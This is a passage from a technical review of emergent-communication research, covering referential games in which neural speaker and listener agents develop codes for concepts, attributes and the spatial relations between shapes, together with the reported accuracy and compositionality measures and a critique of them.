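After training on altered photographs, the symbols matched categories better, though not all of those categories have an English name. One common symbol covered birds on branches, another dogs indoors, and another objects that glow in the dark. The symbols matched categories about as well as the 2,048 clusters that Dessì and colleagues made from SimCLR's own vectors (0.59). This is a demanding comparison because the clustering's only purpose was to sort the vectors.

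The game also trained the agents' vision. A simple classifier using features from the speaker's network correctly classified 59.0 per cent of new ImageNet photographs, against 60.6 per cent with SimCLR's features. With features from agents trained on identical photographs, it classified fewer than 5 per cent correctly. Mihai and Hare had used a different loss and kind of network from SimCLR and still benefited from its image alterations, which led them to credit the altered views more than the form of the loss.

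Altering the views doesn't help every kind of agent. In tests by Dessì and colleagues, it lowered the accuracy of the older "informed" speaker from 31.2 to 27.7 per cent and raised its accuracy on noise from chance to 3.6 per cent.

All the messages in this game were single symbols, so they can't be compositional. Dessì and colleagues name longer messages as their next priority.

### Which attributes stay in the messages

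The analysis by Ben Zion and colleagues implies that details of the speaker's picture that give no information about the listener's picture can't help the listener, but do no harm if messages are plentiful. Halfway through training, Choi's agents still had dozens of names for each object. Agents come under pressure to drop such details when messages are scarce, or when so many names are hard to learn.

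Only some differences between the views make a detail useless. Moving an object to a random cell makes the speaker's row and column nearly useless to the listener. A little noise, though, leaves the broad pattern of light and dark pixels intact, and a rotation applied to one picture can be reversed. With noise or rotation, almost everything the speaker sees is still informative about what the listener sees, so a hash of the photograph continues to work.

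The same reasoning applies to details that people consider important. If a program recolours each agent's photograph independently, a car's colour becomes about as useless as the brightness of one pixel. The experimenter decides which details count as accidental by choosing what to alter. That choice is more natural in a game like the one in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026), where the speaker hears a dog bark and the listener looks for a picture of a dog, because the sound and the picture have little in common except the kind of thing they come from.

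Agents can leave an attribute out of their messages even when both of them see it. In an earlier experiment, Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not*, gave both agents the same list of five features with four possible values each. The speaker had more than enough symbols to name all 1,024 objects but used only about 50, and the listener still picked the target over a single distractor in 98.6 per cent of rounds. In each run, the symbols carried much more information about three of the features than about the other two, but which three varied between runs.

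The researchers then gave 75 per cent of objects the same value of the first feature, so two random objects differed on it only 41 per cent of the time, down from 75 per cent. Information about this feature fell from 0.62 to 0.07 bits, while information about each of the others rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8 bits. The agents still saw the first feature clearly, but it was now a poor way to tell the target from the distractor.

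How much an attribute helps also depends on what the messages already convey. Shape was nearly useless to Rodríguez Luna's baseline agents because position, colour and size already separated most pictures. It became useful when objects moved between the views and position no longer helped, but it was still the first attribute to be conveyed less accurately when message length was penalised. In the game with moved objects, the penalty reduced the reading network's accuracy for shape from 84 to 65 per cent, while its accuracy for colour stayed at 99. Choi and colleagues got their agents to communicate shape by changing the pairs of objects rather than the views.

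The speaker's visual network also has to represent the attribute. In Lazaridou and colleagues' games with one distractor, moving the object at first led to a code of eight messages that mostly described colour. The speaker's visual network represented shape poorly, as it did in their later five-colour version.

Position behaved in the opposite way. A simple classifier could read the object's position from the speaker's internal representation 89 per cent of the time when both agents saw the same picture, and 86 per cent of the time when the object moved. The speaker still represented the object's position, although mentioning it no longer helped. The picture contained only one object, so the speaker could not instead describe its position relative to another object, as in "left of the box".

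## Games about categories instead of single objects

When an object moves or changes colour between the two views, the speaker still sees a single target, and only many rounds of reward can teach it which features to mention. The relevant features are much clearer when the speaker sees several different targets. Ten red triangles of different sizes in different places, for example, have only colour and shape in common. Mu and Goodman built two new games around such sets in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021). They argue that generalisations are crucial to human language, since a parent has to warn a child about all lions and not just one, and that a game about a single object is unlikely to produce them.

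### Three versions of one game

In each version, the speaker sees some targets and some distractors and knows which are which. The listener sees a mixed set and decides separately whether each picture is a target, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Game | Targets | What the listener sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | Copies of one picture | The speaker's pictures |
| Set game | Different pictures that fit one concept | The speaker's pictures |
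| Concept game | Different pictures that fit one concept | Other pictures that fit the concept, and other distractors |

With one target and one distractor, the concept game is much like the game with different photographs that Lazaridou and colleagues introduced in 2016.

Mu and Goodman used two collections of pictures. In the first, ShapeWorld, each object has one of five shapes and one of six colours. The ordinary game used the 30 combinations of shape and colour, such as "red triangle". The other two games used 312 concepts, which also included single attributes ("blue") and logical combinations ("blue or rectangle"). Each round had ten targets and ten distractors, and messages had up to five symbols from an alphabet of 14. The second collection was bird photographs, with 100 species for training and 50 for testing. Each round with these had five targets and five distractors, and messages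 had up to eight symbols from an alphabet of 20.

The table gives averages over five runs. For ShapeWorld, the unseen concepts are the fifth that Mu and Goodman withheld from training.

| Pictures and game | Accuracy, familiar concepts | Accuracy, unseen concepts | Variety of messages per concept | Match between messages and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeWorld, ordinary | 97% | 98% | 7.3 | 0.04 |
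| ShapeWorld, set | 92% | 87% | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| ShapeWorld, concept | 88% | 75% | 2.4 | 0.66 |
| Birds, ordinary | 93% | 89% | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| Birds, set | 89% | 78% | 5.2 | 0.17 |
| Birds, concept | 88% | 73% | 4.1 | 0.26 |

The variety is the conditional entropy H(M | C), which is zero if the speaker always uses the same message for a concept. The match is the adjusted mutual information between messages and concepts:

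AMI = [ I(M ; C) − E ] ÷ [ max( H(M), H(C) ) − E ]

Here E is the mutual information expected if messages and concepts were paired at random. The score is about 0 for a random pairing and 1 when every concept has its own message.

Accuracy was lower in the concept game than in the ordinary game, especially on unseen concepts, but the messages were far more consistent. Speakers in the concept game usually called red triangles "deeee", whereas speakers in the ordinary game used a huge range of messages for them. But messages can be consistent without being compositional, since even Code B has a perfect AMI.

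Topographic similarity comes closer to measuring structure, but it requires a distance between concepts. One distance Mu and Goodman used counts the edits that turn one logical formula into another. With this distance, the average topographic similarity in ShapeWorld was 0.00 for the ordinary game, 0.12 for the set game and 0.09 for the concept game. For birds, where the concepts are lists of features such as beak shape, the scores were 0.04, 0.37 and 0.40, in the same order. The ShapeWorld scores may be low partly because of the distance used. "Red" and "not red" are only one edit apart, even though no object fits both and a sensible language might well give them very different messages.

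### Testing agents on games they had not trained on

The ShapeWorld scores also come from different sets of concepts, one with 30 simple concepts and the other with 312 more varied ones. Mu and Goodman's tests across games avoid much of this problem because they include all three kinds of agents playing the ordinary game.

| ShapeWorld test | Trained on ordinary game | Trained on set game | Trained on concept game |
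|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary game | 98% | 91% | 83% |
| Accuracy, set game | 56% | 90% | 83% |
| Accuracy, concept game | 50% | 90% | 82% |
| Topographic similarity, ordinary game | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Agents trained on the ordinary game could tell a listener which red triangle they meant, but their messages were useless for finding other red triangles, even though Mu and Goodman tested them only on the 30 combinations they knew from that game. Agents trained on sets did just as well when the listener saw different pictures, which they had never practised. With birds, however, their score fell from 84 to 75 per cent.

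The messages that set-game and concept-game agents used for simple combinations of colour and shape also had a good deal of structure. The comparison is still imperfect because these agents had trained on single attributes too, and a speaker that already has a message for "red" may more easily reuse part of it for "red triangle".

### Many targets against unshared examples

The set game adds many different targets to the ordinary game, and the concept game also shows the speaker and listener separate pictures. The many targets seem to matter more. In ShapeWorld, they raised AMI from 0.04 to 0.59, while separate pictures raised it only to 0.66, a difference no larger than the typical spread between runs. For birds, the two gains were about equal: many targets raised AMI from 0.05 to 0.17, and separate pictures raised it to 0.26. Separate pictures also lowered accuracy on unseen concepts by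 12 points in ShapeWorld and 5 for birds.

Mu and Goodman also varied the number of targets, with an equal number of distractors. Topographic similarity rose with the number of targets in both games and both collections, with rank correlations from 0.39 to 0.90. With only one target, giving the agents separate pictures made the messages more structured for birds but not for ShapeWorld. So separate pictures are not necessary for more structured messages, and not always sufficient.

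A rough calculation suggests why many targets help even when both agents see the same pictures. Suppose every message acted as an arbitrary yes-or-no rule, with a one-half chance of accepting any picture. In the ordinary game, a rule has to accept one picture and reject ten, which happens by chance once in 2¹¹ = 2,048 times. ShapeWorld has about 540,000 possible five-symbol messages, so about 260 of them would work. In the set game, a rule has to accept ten different pictures and reject ten, which happens about once in a million times, so the expected number of working messages is only about 0.5. In the concept game, a rule that fits the speaker's pictures by chance doesn't help, because the listener sees different pictures.

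The speaker's design probably helped too. Its network turned each picture into a vector and averaged the vectors of all the targets, so features that vary from one target to the next, such as position, partly cancelled out before the speaker chose its first symbol. Some of the benefit of larger sets may therefore come from the averaging rather than the reward.

### And, or, not

Most of the codes discussed so far only needed to list attributes. A speaker that only lists values can describe a red triangle but cannot say "not red" or "red or triangle", because these require a part of the message that changes how the listener interprets another part. Chaabouni and colleagues acknowledged that the usual measures of compositionality don't cover such constructions.

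In the ordinary game, the target is a single object, so a message for a red triangle might mean "red", "triangle", "red triangle" or "red or triangle". Using sets of objects as targets separates these meanings, because each covers a different set. Of the 30 combinations of color and shape in ShapeWorld, "red triangle" covers one, "red" covers five, "red or triangle" covers ten and "not red" covers 25.

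To look for logical operations in the messages, Mu and Goodman tried to learn them from the outside. They trained agents on all 312 concepts and then proceeded in three steps:

1. For each single attribute, they trained a small language model to imitate the speaker's messages about it.
2. For each operation, they trained another network to turn messages for the parts into a message for the whole. For "and", it might receive a message for "red" and one for "triangle" and have to produce the speaker's message for "red triangle".
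3. They applied these networks to combinations withheld from the second step and gave the resulting messages to the listener.

If the agents' language has something like an "and", a network that learns it from some combinations of concepts should be able to build messages for other combinations. Mu and Goodman used the speaker's messages for the most similar other concept as a baseline.

| Message given to the listener | Accuracy, set-game agents | Accuracy, concept-game agents |
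|---|---|---|
| The speaker's own message | 86% | 84% |
| Message built from the parts | 65% | 70% |
| Message for the closest other concept | 56% | 56% |
| Random message | 50% | 50% |

The constructed messages recovered about 40 per cent of the speaker's advantage over guessing in the set game and almost 60 per cent in the concept game. So the message for a combination depends on the messages for its parts in a way that carries over to new cases. Mu and Goodman note that the remaining gap could mean that the language is only partly compositional or that their networks failed to find the rule.

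This does not show that the language has reusable parts, because the network that combines messages can learn almost any mapping and need not copy anything from its inputs. In one concept-game language, the messages for "yellow triangle" joined symbols from "yellow" and "triangle", much as English does. But the messages for "green triangle" used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle". The test included negation only inside larger combinations, so it provides little evidence about whether the language has a separate "not".

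### Choosing how specific to be

The same object can be called a circle, a blue circle or a small blue circle, and how much a speaker needs to say depends on which other objects are present. Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues (2024) separately varied how specific the concept was and how similar the distractors were to it in *Context Shapes Emergent Communication about Concepts at Different Levels of Abstraction*. Their objects were lists of three to five attributes with 4 to 16 values each. A concept could fix anything from one attribute ("circle") to all of them ("small blue circle"). The distractors could share anywhere from none to all but one of the concept's attributes. As in the concept game, speaker and listener saw different examples, with ten targets and ten distractors each.

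In an earlier version of this game, from 2022, the speaker received a vector marking which attributes were relevant. Speakers either left out the irrelevant ones or sent a symbol indicating that they did not matter. In the 2024 experiment, the speaker had to work out the concept from the ten targets, and its network did not average them as Mu and Goodman's had. The listener still classified 87 to 89 per cent of objects correctly for unseen concepts. Averaging is therefore not essential, at least when the agents receive attributes instead of pictures.

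Kobrock and colleagues compared speakers that saw the distractors with speakers that saw only the targets. Speakers that saw only the targets used much the same messages whatever the distractors were. They had to be specific every time, because whether "circle" was enough depended on distractors they couldn't see. Speakers that saw the distractors adjusted their messages to them. When the distractors had little in common with the targets, the match between messages and concepts was 0.89 for speakers that saw the distractors and 0.95 for those that didn't, on a scale where 1 means that each concept has its own message. When the distractors were very similar to the targets, it was 0.95 for both.

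Different concepts shared a message more often when the distractors were easy, so the lower match fits the idea that the speaker sometimes just said "circle". The effect is small, and the reward did not favour shorter or vaguer messages. But it means a speaker can have good reasons to use one message for several concepts, and measures based on a fixed message for each concept will penalise this.

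*Agents generalize to novel levels of abstraction by using adaptive linguistic strategies* (Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on communicating at a level of abstraction they had not trained on. Some agents trained on all concepts except the most specific, and others on all except the most generic.

| Unfamiliar level | Accuracy across six worlds | Test messages already used in training |
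|---|---|---|
| Most specific ("small blue circle") | 82–96% | 44–66% |
| Most generic ("circle") | 63–84% | 74–100% |

The speakers often combined familiar symbols into new messages for specific concepts, but mostly reused whole messages for generic ones. A message reused for "circle" might originally have meant "blue circle", which is too narrow, or might have been a vague message the speaker had used for several kinds of circle when the distractors were easy.

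Kobrock and colleagues conclude that composition helps agents move to more specific concepts but not to more generic ones. They cite topographic similarity, which was high for the unfamiliar specific concepts and almost zero for the generic ones. The second result is hard to interpret because of how they measure the distance between two concepts. For every member of one concept, they find the nearest member of the other, then take the largest of these gaps. Any circle becomes a square, or a blue thing, by changing one attribute, so if all members are counted, every pair of the most generic concepts is exactly one step apart. Since these distances don't vary, even a perfectly compositional language would get no meaningful score, and the reuse of old messages is better evidence for the conclusion.

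### Learning words before phrases

Mu and Goodman's agents had to discover single attributes and, at the same time, ways to combine them. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2025) separated the two tasks in *CtD* ("Composition through Decomposition").

In the decomposition stage, the speaker sees 20 targets that share one concept, such as 20 blue objects of various shapes, and sends one symbol. The listener picks a single target from among 20 distractors. The symbols come from a codebook, a list of vectors that the agents learn during training. The speaker averages its targets into one vector z and sends the codebook vector w that is nearest to it. Besides the loss for wrong choices, training minimises

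‖ sg[z] − w ‖² + ‖ z − sg[w] ‖²

where sg marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. The first term moves the codebook vector towards the speaker's vector, and the second does the reverse, so each codebook vector settles at the centre of a group of similar inputs.

In the composition stage, the targets share several concepts, such as "blue" and "triangle". The speaker now sends one codebook vector for each concept in the phrase, choosing those nearest to its own vector for the targets. This works if its vector for blue triangles is close to the vectors for both "blue" and "triangle". None of the test phrases appear in training.

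Carmeli and colleagues used lists of five attributes, each with ten possible values, and shapes that varied in colour, shape and position. They also used pairs of handwritten digits, and QR codes that contained the same information as the attribute lists. The symbol match is the share of symbols that agree with the best one-to-one pairing of symbols and concepts.

| Data | Accuracy: composition only | Accuracy: decomposition only | Accuracy: both stages | Symbol match: composition only | Symbol match: decomposition only | Symbol match: both stages |
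|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute lists | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapes | 26% | 81% | 99% | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of digits | 41% | 89% | 81% | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| QR codes | 98% | 48% | 95% | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

When objects were represented as attribute lists, agents that had only exchanged single symbols could describe new objects with five symbols, without further training or mistakes. These codes are among the most clearly compositional in any referential game. The perfect code scored only 0.05 on positional disentanglement because its symbols could come in any order.

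### What the method depends on

The perfect scores depend heavily on the experimenter, who has to assemble the sets of blue things, triangles and so on for decomposition. This in effect tells the agents what the concepts are. They learn to recognise and combine these concepts, but they don't discover that the world is best divided into colours and shapes. Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a list of concepts, and they call learning without one an essential next step.

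The speaker also needs to see more than one target. When it saw only one during decomposition, compositionality scores for the attribute lists dropped almost to chance. From a single blue circle, the speaker can't tell whether the symbol should mean "blue" or "circle". Two targets were enough to avoid most of this drop.

The codebook also matters, since agents with an ordinary Gumbel-Softmax channel did not benefit from the two stages. With attribute lists, they reached 99 per cent accuracy on new phrases without a decomposition stage, but their symbol match was 0.23. Chaabouni and colleagues had found the same pattern. The codebook normally had as many vectors as there were concepts. When Carmeli and colleagues gave one version 15 vectors for ten digits, it used only four, and accuracy fell to 34 per cent. Another version, which revived unused vectors, remained accurate but developed synonyms.

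Carmeli and colleagues also set the message length to the number of concepts in the phrase. Longer messages lowered accuracy and compositionality, and the method cannot yet set the length automatically.

Finally, the data must have parts that a network can separate. Changing "ceramic" to "leather" in a QR code alters the pattern, but not in any simple visual way. After the decomposition stage alone, about half of the symbols for QR codes still matched a concept. The composition stage then doubled accuracy but destroyed most of this match, so that two phrases differing in one concept could have no symbols in common. Reward alone did not preserve the reusable words, even when the agents had already partly learned them. The AMI of this code was still 0.96, which confirms that AMI reveals little about the parts of a message.

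Photographs of everyday objects gave mixed results. Decomposition raised the symbol match only from 0.58 to 0.64, and accuracy from 63 to 65 per cent. When the speaker saw one photograph instead of 20 during composition, accuracy rose to 92 per cent, but the match fell to 0.36. A single photograph apparently gave the agents other details to use, as in Mu and Goodman's ordinary game.

Six of the 17 concepts for shapes were positions, three horizontal and three vertical, and the agents learned a symbol for each. Each picture held only one shape, so these were positions in the picture rather than relative to another object. The photographs showed two or three objects, such as a cat and a banana, but the phrases only named them. Because the order of the symbols carries no meaning, a speaker that added a symbol for "left of" would still send the same message for a cat to the left of a banana and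 a banana to the left of a cat.

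## Two objects and their relative position

To describe a cat to the left of a banana, a speaker has to convey the two objects, the spatial relation between them, and which object is on the left. None of the agents discussed so far clearly did this. Most of them saw only one object at a time, and the agents of Kouwenhoven and colleagues did about as well on pictures that differed in how objects were related as on random noise. In *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication*, Feng, An and Lu (2023) gave agents pictures of two shapes. The agents learned to communicate the arrangement only when the speaker and the listener saw different pictures of it. Feng and colleagues conclude that input variation is necessary for communicating positional relationships, but their experiment can't establish that.

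### Two shapes and four directions

Each picture shows two white shapes on a black background. There are five kinds of shape, and one shape lies to the right of the other, directly above it, above and to its left, or above and to its right. The opposite directions are redundant, since a circle to the left of a square is also a square to the right of a circle. This gives 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 combinations, including 20 in which both shapes are the same. Feng and colleagues used 80 combinations for training and withheld the other 20.

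The speaker sends exactly six symbols from an alphabet of five, so it has 15,625 possible messages. Three symbols would be enough for a compositional code, one for each shape and one for the direction. The listener chooses among 32 candidates in training and 20 in tests, so random guessing in tests succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Each agent has its own visual network, which starts untrained. The speaker learns with REINFORCE and the listener with ordinary gradients.

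### Fixed, shared and separate pictures

A program draws the pictures, giving each shape a random size, angle and place that fit the required direction. Feng and colleagues used it to make three versions of the game:

- With fixed pictures, the program draws each combination once, and both agents always see that drawing.
- With shared pictures, it keeps making new drawings of each combination, but both agents see the same drawing of the target.
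- With separate pictures, it draws the target's combination twice, once for the speaker and once for the listener.

All the pictures also contained random noise, which was meant to discourage the agents from relying on single pixels.

The version with shared pictures is the key control. Agents with separate pictures might do better than agents with fixed pictures because they see many drawings of each combination, or because the speaker and listener see different drawings of the target. With shared pictures, each agent sees the same variety of drawings as with separate pictures, but the speaker and listener see the same drawing of the target.

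When the speaker and listener see the same picture, they can win without describing the arrangement. The size, angle and exact position of the shapes differ between candidates, and the speaker has plenty of messages to encode these details. If it spread the pictures evenly over all 15,625 messages by an arbitrary rule, a perfect listener would pick the right one of 20 candidates more than 99.9 per cent of the time. When each agent sees a different picture, most of these details no longer help, just as an object's row and column stopped helping when Rodríguez Luna and colleagues changed its position between the views.

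Feng and colleagues trained five pairs of agents on each version. Agents trained with shared pictures did well on the withheld combinations as long as both still saw the same drawing. Agents trained with fixed pictures also scored far above chance on tests that used fixed pictures. The researchers then tested all the pairs with separate pictures. The table also includes two further tests, with averages over the five runs.

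| Training pictures | Accuracy on new combinations, separate pictures | Combination identified from the message | Combination identified from the speaker's vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Poor | 32.8% | 84.4% |
| Shared | Poor | 31.8% | 76.2% |
| Separate | Nearly 80% | 90.8% | 100% |

Agents trained on shared pictures had seen far more drawings than those trained on fixed ones, but their messages were no more informative, so more varied drawings alone did not help.

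### Testing the messages with a new listener

The accuracy test favours the agents trained on separate pictures, because only they had practised it. A listener trained on shared pictures has never had to match a message to a drawing that the speaker didn't see, so it could fail this test even if the speaker described the shapes and their arrangement perfectly.

The second column of percentages largely answers this objection. Feng and colleagues froze each speaker and had it describe new drawings of the 20 withheld combinations. They then passed the messages to a new listener and trained a simple classifier to name the combination from the listener's internal state. The new listener received no candidate pictures, so it could not be confused by a drawing that differed from the speaker's. The new drawings should not have confused the speakers trained on shared pictures either, because the same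 program had produced those pictures. The score was still only 31.8 per cent, so the messages must be responsible for much of the failure.

The comparison is less fair to the speakers trained on fixed pictures. They had never seen the shapes at other sizes or angles, so their low score could come from trouble with unfamiliar drawings.

The classifier could have scored 90.8 per cent even if the messages had no reusable parts, because it trained on messages about the same 20 combinations it had to name and could have learned an arbitrary name for each. The original listener provides better evidence of regularity, because it chose correctly nearly 80 per cent of the time without training on these combinations. However, Chaabouni and colleagues found that entangled codes can also generalise.

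The last column of the table shows how well a simple classifier could identify the combination from the output of the speaker's visual network. For speakers trained on shared pictures, it succeeded 76.2 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as the classifier given their messages. The visual networks of these speakers apparently captured a good deal of information that the messages left out. Feng and colleagues take the perfect score for separate pictures as a sign that the game is a good way to train vision. An untrained network's score would make this easier to judge, since even networks trained on one drawing per combination reached 84.4 per cent.

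Agents trained on separate pictures also had the highest topographic similarity. To calculate it, Feng and colleagues recorded each picture as a list of two shapes and a direction, and measured the distance between two pictures by counting the entries that differ. This measure is awkward for positions. If a circle moves from the right of a square to its left, the two shapes swap places in the list and the direction stays the same, because "left" is not one of the four directions. Two entries therefore change, although a language with words for "left" and "right" would need to change only one word. The measure also treats "right" as no closer to "top right" than to "top left".

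The 2024 version of the paper lists six messages about withheld combinations: 444040, 444440, 000040, 203113, 203133 and 200311. Feng and colleagues see clear patterns for the different directions. Three of the messages contain only 4s and 0s, and the other three begin with 20 and include 1s and 3s. Six examples are too few to show whether these two groups stand for different directions, but if they do, the direction affects most of the message instead of having its own symbol. That would resemble the code of Choi's agents, which expressed a shape differently depending on the colour.

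### How much of the accuracy requires position

Naming the shapes rules out many of the candidates. The 20 candidates in the test must all, or nearly all, have shown different combinations. If the researchers had drawn them at random with repeats, even a perfect listener would have been right only 64 per cent of the time with separate pictures, because some distractors would have shown the target's combination.

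Suppose each withheld combination appears once among the candidates. A listener that can narrow the candidates to k is right one time in k. The table gives the accuracy of a perfect listener, averaged over all ways of choosing which 20 combinations to withhold.

| What the messages convey | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| The direction only | 20% |
| Both shapes, but nothing about position | 57% |
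| Both shapes and the line they lie on, but not which is at which end | 92% |
| Everything | 100% |

The messages of agents trained on shared pictures identified the combination only 31.8 per cent of the time, well below the 57 per cent they could have reached by naming the shapes. The agents' language was poor at describing what was in the picture, so positional relationships were only part of the problem.

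The agents trained on separate pictures scored above 57 per cent, so they almost certainly conveyed something about position. But they could have reached their accuracy of nearly 80 per cent, and the new listener its 90.8 per cent, without distinguishing a circle to the right of a square from a square to the right of a circle.

### Moving shapes on a grid

Feng and colleagues also used a task that does require this distinction. The speaker sees a drawing of two shapes and sends a message. The listener sees the same two kinds of shape on a three-by-three grid and has to move them, one cell at a time, until they are arranged as in the drawing. It receives a reward of 1 for the move that completes the arrangement and loses 0.01 for each move that doesn't. A round lasts at most 20 moves. The speaker had been trained in the game with separate pictures, and its weights stayed fixed while a new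 listener learned the task by trial and error.

The listener can already see which shapes are on the grid, so a message that only names them is useless. Two different shapes can be arranged in eight ways, along any of four lines and in either order. A listener that knew only the line would have to try one order and, if that was wrong, the other.

The researchers compared the speaker's messages with several other sources of information about the goal.

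| What the listener receives | Result |
|---|---|
| Messages from the trained speaker | Learns quickly |
| The true relationship | Learns slightly faster, to the same level |
| Features from a visual network trained to classify the combinations | Learns more slowly, to the same level |
| Features from a network trained with SimCLR | Learns more slowly, to the same level |
| The drawing itself | Fails to learn |
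| Messages from a speaker that learns from scratch in this task | Does worse |

The listener that received the trained speaker's messages ended up needing about as few moves as the one that received the true relationship, so the messages very likely included which shape goes where. This is stronger evidence for communication about position than the accuracy in the original game. However, Feng and colleagues took the drawings only from the 80 combinations in the training set, so a speaker with a different arbitrary name for each combination would have done just as well.

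They attribute the listener's failure with raw drawings to the difficulty of extracting abstract information from pixels by trial and error, but the difficulty of exploring so many useless actions may have mattered as much. The single listener had to choose a cell as well as a direction, and at most eight of its 36 possible actions moved anything. In another version, two listeners received the same message and each moved one shape, and they succeeded even with raw drawings.

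The grid task was also poorly suited to developing or keeping a language. When Feng and colleagues let the trained speaker continue learning in it, the results dropped to about the level of a speaker that had started from scratch. They suspect that exploration destroyed the language the speaker had already learned.

### Failure with pretrained vision

Separate pictures did not help every agent. Feng and colleagues also trained a visual network with the contrastive method SimCLR, with two drawings of the same combination as each matching pair. They froze this network, gave it to both agents, and trained the agents on separate pictures. The agents did well in training but failed on withheld combinations.

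Feng and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the benefit of showing the agents different drawings may disappear because the pretrained network gives nearly the same vector to all drawings of a combination. The other is that the network has already sorted the combinations, so the agents are under little pressure to put the shapes and the direction into their messages. They can win by using other details of the vectors, and the resulting code doesn't carry over to new combinations.

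The two explanations fit together, though the researchers tested neither. SimCLR's training pushes different combinations apart even when they share a shape, and it does not directly train the network to represent "circle" the same way in every combination. A speaker that receives 80 separate clusters can learn 80 names. In the ordinary game, the visual networks and the code develop together, and separate pictures may have their main effect while the visual networks are still being trained.

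Another experiment with the same collection of pictures suggests that much depends on how the agents use pretrained features. Vanderplaetse, Dupont and Siebert (2024), in *Influence of image encoders and image features transformations in emergent communication*, used two networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. Both agents saw the same picture of the target, and the listener chose among 20 different withheld combinations. The researchers tried three ways of passing on the features: averaging them over the picture, which loses much of the information about where things are; keeping the features from every part of the picture; and keeping them all while setting the initial weights of the next layer so that each feature went to a single unit.

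| Treatment of the features | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Topographic similarity, ResNet-18 | Topographic similarity, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over the picture | 19% | 54% | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| All kept | 34% | 31% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| All kept, special initial weights | 62% | 61% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The special initial weights gave the best accuracy with both networks, but with ResNet-50 they also reduced topographic similarity to a third of its value with averaged features. Vanderplaetse and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy does not imply a more compositional language. Because a single layer had such large effects, Feng's failure with SimCLR might also depend on how the agents read the network's output. That one failure is not enough to show that pretrained vision generally harms generalisation.

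### Other games with separate pictures

An earlier game about relationships had even less success. *TexRel* (Perkins, 2021) used concepts such as a red striped square above a blue dotted one. The relationship was always "above" or "right of", and each object had a colour and a texture. As in Mu and Goodman's concept game, the agents saw different pictures. The speaker received 128, half of which fitted the concept, and the listener had to judge 128 others. Every picture also contained two irrelevant objects.

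The agents judged 67 per cent of pictures correctly for familiar objects and 63 per cent for new pairings of colour and texture, where chance is 50 per cent. Topographic similarity was 0.08 and 0.15 respectively. The pictures that didn't fit the concept differed from it in only one of five attributes, namely the two colours, the two textures and the relationship. If each attribute was equally likely to be the one that differed, agents that conveyed n of the five would be right

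50 + 10n per cent

of the time. A score of 67 per cent therefore corresponds to fewer than two attributes, and nothing shows that the relationship was one of them.

The difficulty apparently lay more in developing a code together than in vision. When Perkins trained the two networks separately on correct descriptions, the speaker reached 99 per cent accuracy on familiar objects and the listener 84 per cent. Adding rounds about colours alone raised topographic similarity for relationships from 0.07 to 0.17, but accuracy on new objects stayed at 56 to 58 per cent.

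So even separate pictures combined with many examples of each concept can fail to produce a good code for relationships. Feng's game was much easier in other respects, because its pictures had no irrelevant objects and no colours, and a listener could eliminate most candidates by shape.

The design of the agents also matters. *Emergent Communication with Attention* (Ri, Ueda and Naradowsky, 2023) used pictures of two items of clothing, such as a T-shirt and a sneaker, placed at random on a black background. The speaker and the listener always saw different examples of the items in different places. Ten kinds of clothing gave 45 pairs, and the researchers withheld 15 of them. Messages had two symbols from an alphabet of 20, so the agents could use one symbol for each item.

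Some agents averaged the features of the whole picture into one vector. Others had an attention mechanism, which let the speaker focus on a different part of the picture for each symbol and let the listener look for the part that best matched each symbol. When both agents had attention, they generalised better and had higher topographic similarity than agents without it. When only one had attention, topographic similarity was not always higher.

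All the agents had separate pictures, so input variation can't explain the difference. Agents with attention also learned the training pairs better, which could account for some of the gain. But a few agent pairs without attention reached similar training accuracy, about 75 per cent, and still had less structured codes. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers reported results for only the ten agents that generalised best in each setting.

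To see what the symbols meant, Ri and colleagues checked which item each agent was focusing on. Some symbols always went with one kind of clothing, while another covered pullovers, coats and shirts. A few symbols had no consistent focus. With 45 candidates, messages containing them succeeded 28 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent overall.

This links parts of messages to parts of pictures more clearly than Feng and colleagues do, but the messages only had to name the items. The items' positions were random and differed between the agents, so "left of" would have been useless. A symbol for a relationship would also depend on both items at once, so agents that learn to focus on one item per symbol might find such a symbol harder to develop.

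### Whether agents can do without separate pictures

The control with shared pictures shows that, in Feng's game, seeing many drawings could not replace having the two agents see different ones. It does not show that input variation is necessary in general, because Feng and colleagues did not test other pressures. The most obvious one to test is showing both agents the same set of targets, as in Mu and Goodman's set game. Ten drawings of a circle to the right of a square, with different sizes and angles, might make messages about direction more consistent even if both agents saw the same ten.

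*The Emergence of Compositional Languages in Multi-entity Referential Games* (Akkerman, Le and Alhama, 2024) reports an experiment in which agents with identical pictures did communicate about position. Each picture showed two different shapes in separate cells of a two-by-two grid. With 50 shapes and six ways to choose the two cells, there were 50 × 49 × 6 = 14,700 items, each with a single picture. In tests with 20 candidates, where chance is 5 per cent, the agents were often right more than 70 per cent of the time.

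To see what the messages reflected, Akkerman and colleagues calculated topographic similarity with the distance between items based only on shapes or only on positions. For agents that saw pictures, similarity was low for shapes, higher for positions, and higher still when the researchers treated the two occupied cells as a single unit. The agents therefore seem to have described the layout of the whole grid, such as "top row", more than the position of each shape.

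This shows that messages can have some positional structure without separate pictures. It doesn't refute Feng and colleagues, because the positions here are places in the picture. Two shapes side by side have the same relative position whether they are in the top row or the bottom row, but the agents had good reason to treat the two cases as different. The test also resembles Feng's version with fixed pictures, in which agents did fairly well until their pictures stopped matching.

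An accuracy of 70 per cent also does not require a detailed description. With random candidates, a perfect listener could reach it if the messages sorted the 14,700 items into about 26 equally common groups. Messages that distinguished only the six layouts would allow 29 per cent accuracy, and roughly dividing the shapes into four or five types as well would raise it to about 70 per cent.

### Relative position or place in the picture

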